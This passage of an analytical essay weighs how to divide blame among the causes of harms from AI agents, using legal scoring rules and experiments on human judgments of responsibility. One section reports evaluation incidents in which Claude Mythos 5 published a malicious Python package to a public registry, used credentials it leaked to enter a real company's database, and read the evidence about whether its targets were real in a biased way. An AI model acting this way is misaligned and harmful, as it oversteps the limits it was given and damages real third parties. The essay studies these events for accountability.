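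If a rule charged the full loss to every but-for cause and nothing to anyone else, each vendor's improvement would save that vendor exactly as much as it saved the owner, whether one message was enough or both were needed. But the owner would collect nothing after run 1, where neither message is a but-for cause. No set of payments can always compensate the owner exactly once and also give every vendor the full benefit of its own precautions.

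### An open connection and a reckless model

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a real case with this structure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked them to break into fictional companies' computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

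In one test, the model Claude Mythos 5 read that employees of its fictional target would install a Python package that did not yet exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its login details to the model. The model used those details to enter the company's live database.

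The open connection and the model's conduct were both necessary for the harm. The package would never have reached PyPI from a sealed environment, and an open connection would have done no harm if the model had stayed within the exercise, so each scores 1. If the security company had lost $100,000, multiplying that loss by each score would give payments totaling $200,000.

Anthropic changed its account of the incidents, but not in any way that would affect these scores. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In a longer assessment in September, it disclosed a fourth incident and concluded that its models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged that 79% came from real systems. During the test itself, the model clearly made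 that judgment in its written reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. These findings bear on fault, but the conduct was a but-for cause of the harm whether or not the model's mistake was reasonable.

An open connection can also be deliberate. In a separate incident, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute chose to give Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

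The choice between judging the run and judging the risk matters most for the third model in Anthropic's July report, an unreleased research model. It broke into other organisations' systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Judged by the run, it deserves some credit for stopping. But when Anthropic replayed the test from that point, for up to ten actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so judged by the risk it was nearly as dangerous as one that would have carried on. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real.

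Replays can also test what a different instruction would have done. The prompts had set no limits on where the models could look, and in July Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept them off the internet. In the later experiments, Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder to attack only the named targets. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came just before a harmful step, and in 40% when it came three steps earlier. These results don't settle the July claim, because an instruction in the original prompt would have had to stay effective for hours, but would also have reached the model before it committed to a plan.

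Anthropic warns that these replays begin partway through a run, after the model has misbehaved, and that another model simulates some of the responses from outside systems. In a separate simulation built from scratch, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic reported all of these rates about its own models. It has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents.

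### Rescaling and a share for institutions

The simplest way to avoid double charging is to divide each score by the sum of the scores. The open connection and the model's conduct would then each account for $50,000 of a $100,000 loss.

The answer depends on how many necessary conditions the investigator lists. The security company's scanner also had to leak its login details, so adding that event reduces each share to a third. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it applies to its released models, which it says would have blocked the attack, and adding that decision reduces each share to a quarter. Anthropic's share would then be a half if it answered for both the model's conduct and the missing safeguards, or a third if the investigator counted those two as one. The Shapley value depends on the list in the same way, because it also divides a loss equally among events that were all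 necessary. Every defendant would therefore have a reason to add other people's acts to the list.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, make the total equal 1 by leaving room for a share that no individual party bears. They measure a party's causal contribution as

Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, with that party's decisions removed or neutralised)

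holding other conditions fixed where that makes sense. If a reasonably informed party in the same role could have foreseen the harm, the party's share is proportional to this contribution. Otherwise the share is 0. The remainder goes to institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring or compensation but failed to do so.

A residual share covers losses that the other measures leave unassigned. In the example of two vehicles in snow, 0.12 of the crash risk belonged to neither vehicle. Under Hu and colleagues' proposal, a road authority that could have gritted the junction but didn't might bear that share. A residual share also avoids making a vendor pay for a harm it couldn't have foreseen merely because somebody has to pay.

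But the formula works like a but-for test, so in run 1 both contributions are 0 and the institutions bear the whole $100,000. If no institution could have prevented the leak, the owner bears the loss. For the two halves of a password, each contribution is 1, but "proportional" doesn't determine the shares. Hu and colleagues' conditions allow the vendors to owe half each, or a quarter each with institutions bearing the other half.

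Hu and colleagues' worked example doesn't resolve this. A monitor watches an agent browse the web and flags patterns that tend to precede failure. One pattern, a misdirected search query, has a risk score of 0.510 and typically appears a quarter of the way through the run. Another, leaving the site for an outside search engine, has a score of 0.434. Hu and colleagues assign responsibility for the first to the developer of the agent's search skill, for not setting limits on retrieval, and for the second to the platform operator, for not restricting navigation, but they don't calculate anyone's share. The risk scores measure how well a pattern predicts failure, and a good predictor need not be a cause, as with Halpern's barometer.

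### Choosing a die and rolling it

People also have to choose between the actual run and the risk when they judge one another. *The dice are cast* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev, 2010) reports an experiment in which three computer players formed a team, and each chose one of three dice that differed in price and in the chance of a high roll. The team won if its total exceeded a threshold. Participants rated each player's responsibility by both the die chosen and the number rolled, but more of them went by the choice than by the roll. Cushman and colleagues had found the opposite in 2009, so which one people favor may depend on the setting.

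The choice of die corresponds to a vendor's decision to release an agent with a known failure rate, and the roll corresponds to what the agent then does. Most of these participants might therefore have some sympathy with the view that agent A's vendor bears responsibility even in run 2, although they were not deciding whether the vendor should pay $86,364.

### Experiments on the score

The 2004 score predicts some human judgments well. In Gerstenberg and Lagnado's *Spreading the blame* (2010), 69 people played a game in which they had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complex diagram. Each played with three computer teammates. After each of ten rounds, participants saw everyone's answers and the team's result, then rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10.

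Three groups played under different rules for winning. In the first, the players' errors had to total no more than six. In the second, every player had to be within two of the right answer, and in the third, at least one player had to be exactly right. Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared the ratings with three models. One matched responsibility to the size of a player's error, one gave full responsibility only to but-for causes, and one was Chockler and Halpern's 2004 score. If every player has to be within two and the four are off by 4, 1, 2 and 3, the but-for model gives everyone 0, because two players failed and neither could have changed the result alone. Chockler and Halpern's score gives 1/2 to each of those two and 0 to the others.

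The median correlation with participants' ratings was 0.61 for the 2004 score, 0.46 for the but-for model and 0.42 for the error model. The 2004 score fitted 52 of the 69 participants best, and the error model fitted the other 17. But participants still assigned more blame for larger errors when the size of the error did not affect the result. Similarly, people would probably blame the person who left 900 pounds of garbage on the porch more than the one who left 100.

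People might also produce this result by dividing a fixed amount of blame equally among everyone who failed. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) used a team task to test between the two explanations. The team wins if players C and D both succeed and at least one of players A and B does. Player B is therefore a substitute for player A, while player C is a complement, whose success is useless unless player A or player B also succeeds.

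The participants were 83 students in Jerusalem, who used a seven-point scale, and 61 in London, who used a scale from 0 to 10. The table compares their average blame for player A with the two predictions:

| Who succeeded | Equal division | 2004 score | Jerusalem | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| Only B | 1/3 | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| Only C | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
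| C and D | 1/2 | 1 | not tested | 6.95 |

Equal division predicts the same blame for player A whether only player B or only player C succeeds. Participants in both places blamed player A less when player B had succeeded, which supports the score over equal division. However, the score also predicted that player C's success alone would raise player A's blame, and it did not do so significantly.

Chockler and Halpern's measure also did not predict that participants would blame players C and D more than players A and B when all four failed. Everyone scores 1/3 because each player needs two other changes to become decisive. But player A can become decisive in only one way, if players C and D succeed, while player C can become decisive in two, if player D and either A or B succeed. Participants seemed to take the number of ways into account, as Baier and colleagues think a measure should.

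They did not follow the Shapley value closely either. When only player C succeeded, the Shapley value gives player D 2/3 and players A and B 1/6 each, so player D's share is four times player A's. The London students rated player D 7.07 and player A 6.00. Ratings on a scale are not shares of a total, but these two look more like the 2004 measure's equal scores of 1/2 than a ratio of four to one.

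### Who mattered beforehand

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, explain the remaining differences with a second factor, criticality, which is how important a player seemed before anyone acted. The first factor, pivotality, is how close the player came to changing the result, and they measure it with the 2004 score. They give a criticality of 1 to a player whose success is necessary, and divide 1 equally among players who can substitute for one another.

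They tested this on 40 people recruited online, who judged teams of different sizes playing under different rules. When criticality stayed the same, average responsibility rose from 48 on the slider as the player came closer to being decisive, and reached 90 when the player was decisive. When two players were equally close to being decisive, participants gave more responsibility to the more critical one. In one comparison, they gave the more critical player 66 and the other 25. The 2004 score alone correlated at 0.77 with the ratings, and adding criticality raised the correlation to 0.90.

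Criticality can even lead people to rank cases in the opposite order from the score. If all four players on a team fail when one success would have been enough to win, each is a but-for cause with a score of 1. If all four fail when the team needed every player to succeed, each scores 1/4. Participants blamed a player more in the second case, where the team had depended on that player from the start.

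The same reversal might occur with the leaked file. When either agent can leak the whole file, keeping it secret requires restraint from both, so each agent's criticality is 1. When each message holds half of a password, restraint from one agent is enough, so each agent's criticality is 1/2. People might therefore blame each agent more in run 1 than after a two-part leak, although each agent's 2004 score is lower in run 1 (1/2) than in the two-part leak (1).

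People also consider how easily the same act could have failed to produce the outcome. In *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020) showed 102 people a game in which a dart throw determined whether the player rolled one, two or three dice. The player won with a total of at least six, which comes up in 1 of 6 possible rolls with one die, 26 of 36 with two and 206 of 216 with three. Participants held the thrower more responsible for a win when a larger share of the possible rolls would have won.

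A throw that earns more dice also makes a win more likely, so this experiment could not show which of the two mattered. Grinfeld and colleagues illustrate the difference with two drugs for an illness from which 20% of patients recover untreated. One drug cures 60% of patients under either of two equally likely conditions. The other cures everyone under the first condition and only 20% under the second. Both cure 60% overall, but the first drug helps under both conditions and the second under only one. In three further experiments that held the increase in probability constant, people still judged agents more responsible when their acts led to the outcome in more circumstances. The last experiment found no such effect on judgments of how strongly the act had caused the outcome.

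This suggests that people assign less responsibility to a less dependable cause, even if it raises the probability of the outcome just as much. An agent that leaked a file only because of a rare combination of instructions might seem less responsible than one that would have leaked it under almost any instructions. Both would get the same 2004 score if each message was a but-for cause of its leak.

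### From ratings to verdicts

Jurors share these intuitions, so the experiments may help predict how a jury will divide fault or what settlement vendors might reach. For instance, a lawyer for agent B's vendor might have trouble persuading jurors that B mattered less merely because another agent had leaked the file too. The experiments could also help clarify vague legal phrases such as "causative potency", if courts use them in their everyday sense.

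The ratings do not translate into payments, because participants rated each player on a separate slider and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. Lagnado and colleagues conclude that people are willing to hold several individuals fully responsible for one outcome, and compare this to murder sentences, which do not get shorter when there are more killers. A juror could consistently give both halves of the password full responsibility and still think that the owner should recover $100,000 only once.

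Judgments of causal responsibility also leave out the reasons that can excuse an act. Lagnado and colleagues describe a police siege in London in which three marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them. Each of three wounds would have been fatal by itself. The 2004 score is 1/3 for each marksman and 1 for the barrister, whose conduct led the police to fire. An inquest jury found that the marksmen had fired lawfully. It criticised how the police handled the siege but decided that their failings had not contributed to the death, a conclusion the barrister's family disputed. The legal outcome depended on whether the shooting was justified and on what would have happened if the police had let his wife speak to him. A survey of people's intuitions could not settle either question.

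There is also little reason to assume that people judge AI agents as they judge players in a game. Participants in the triangle experiment knew that their teammates were computer players and rated them on the same scale they used for themselves, but those players only supplied numbers. None of these experiments involved an agent that could choose among many actions, or asked participants to divide a bill between the companies behind two such agents.

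A party to a dispute may be a poor judge of it. Lagnado and colleagues suspect that people are good at constructing causal models and imagined alternatives that favour their own side. In a claim over the malicious Python package, each side could emphasise but-for causes that help its case. Irregular could point to how far Mythos 5 went to publish the package, Anthropic could point to the open connection, and both could point to the scanner that gave away its login details.
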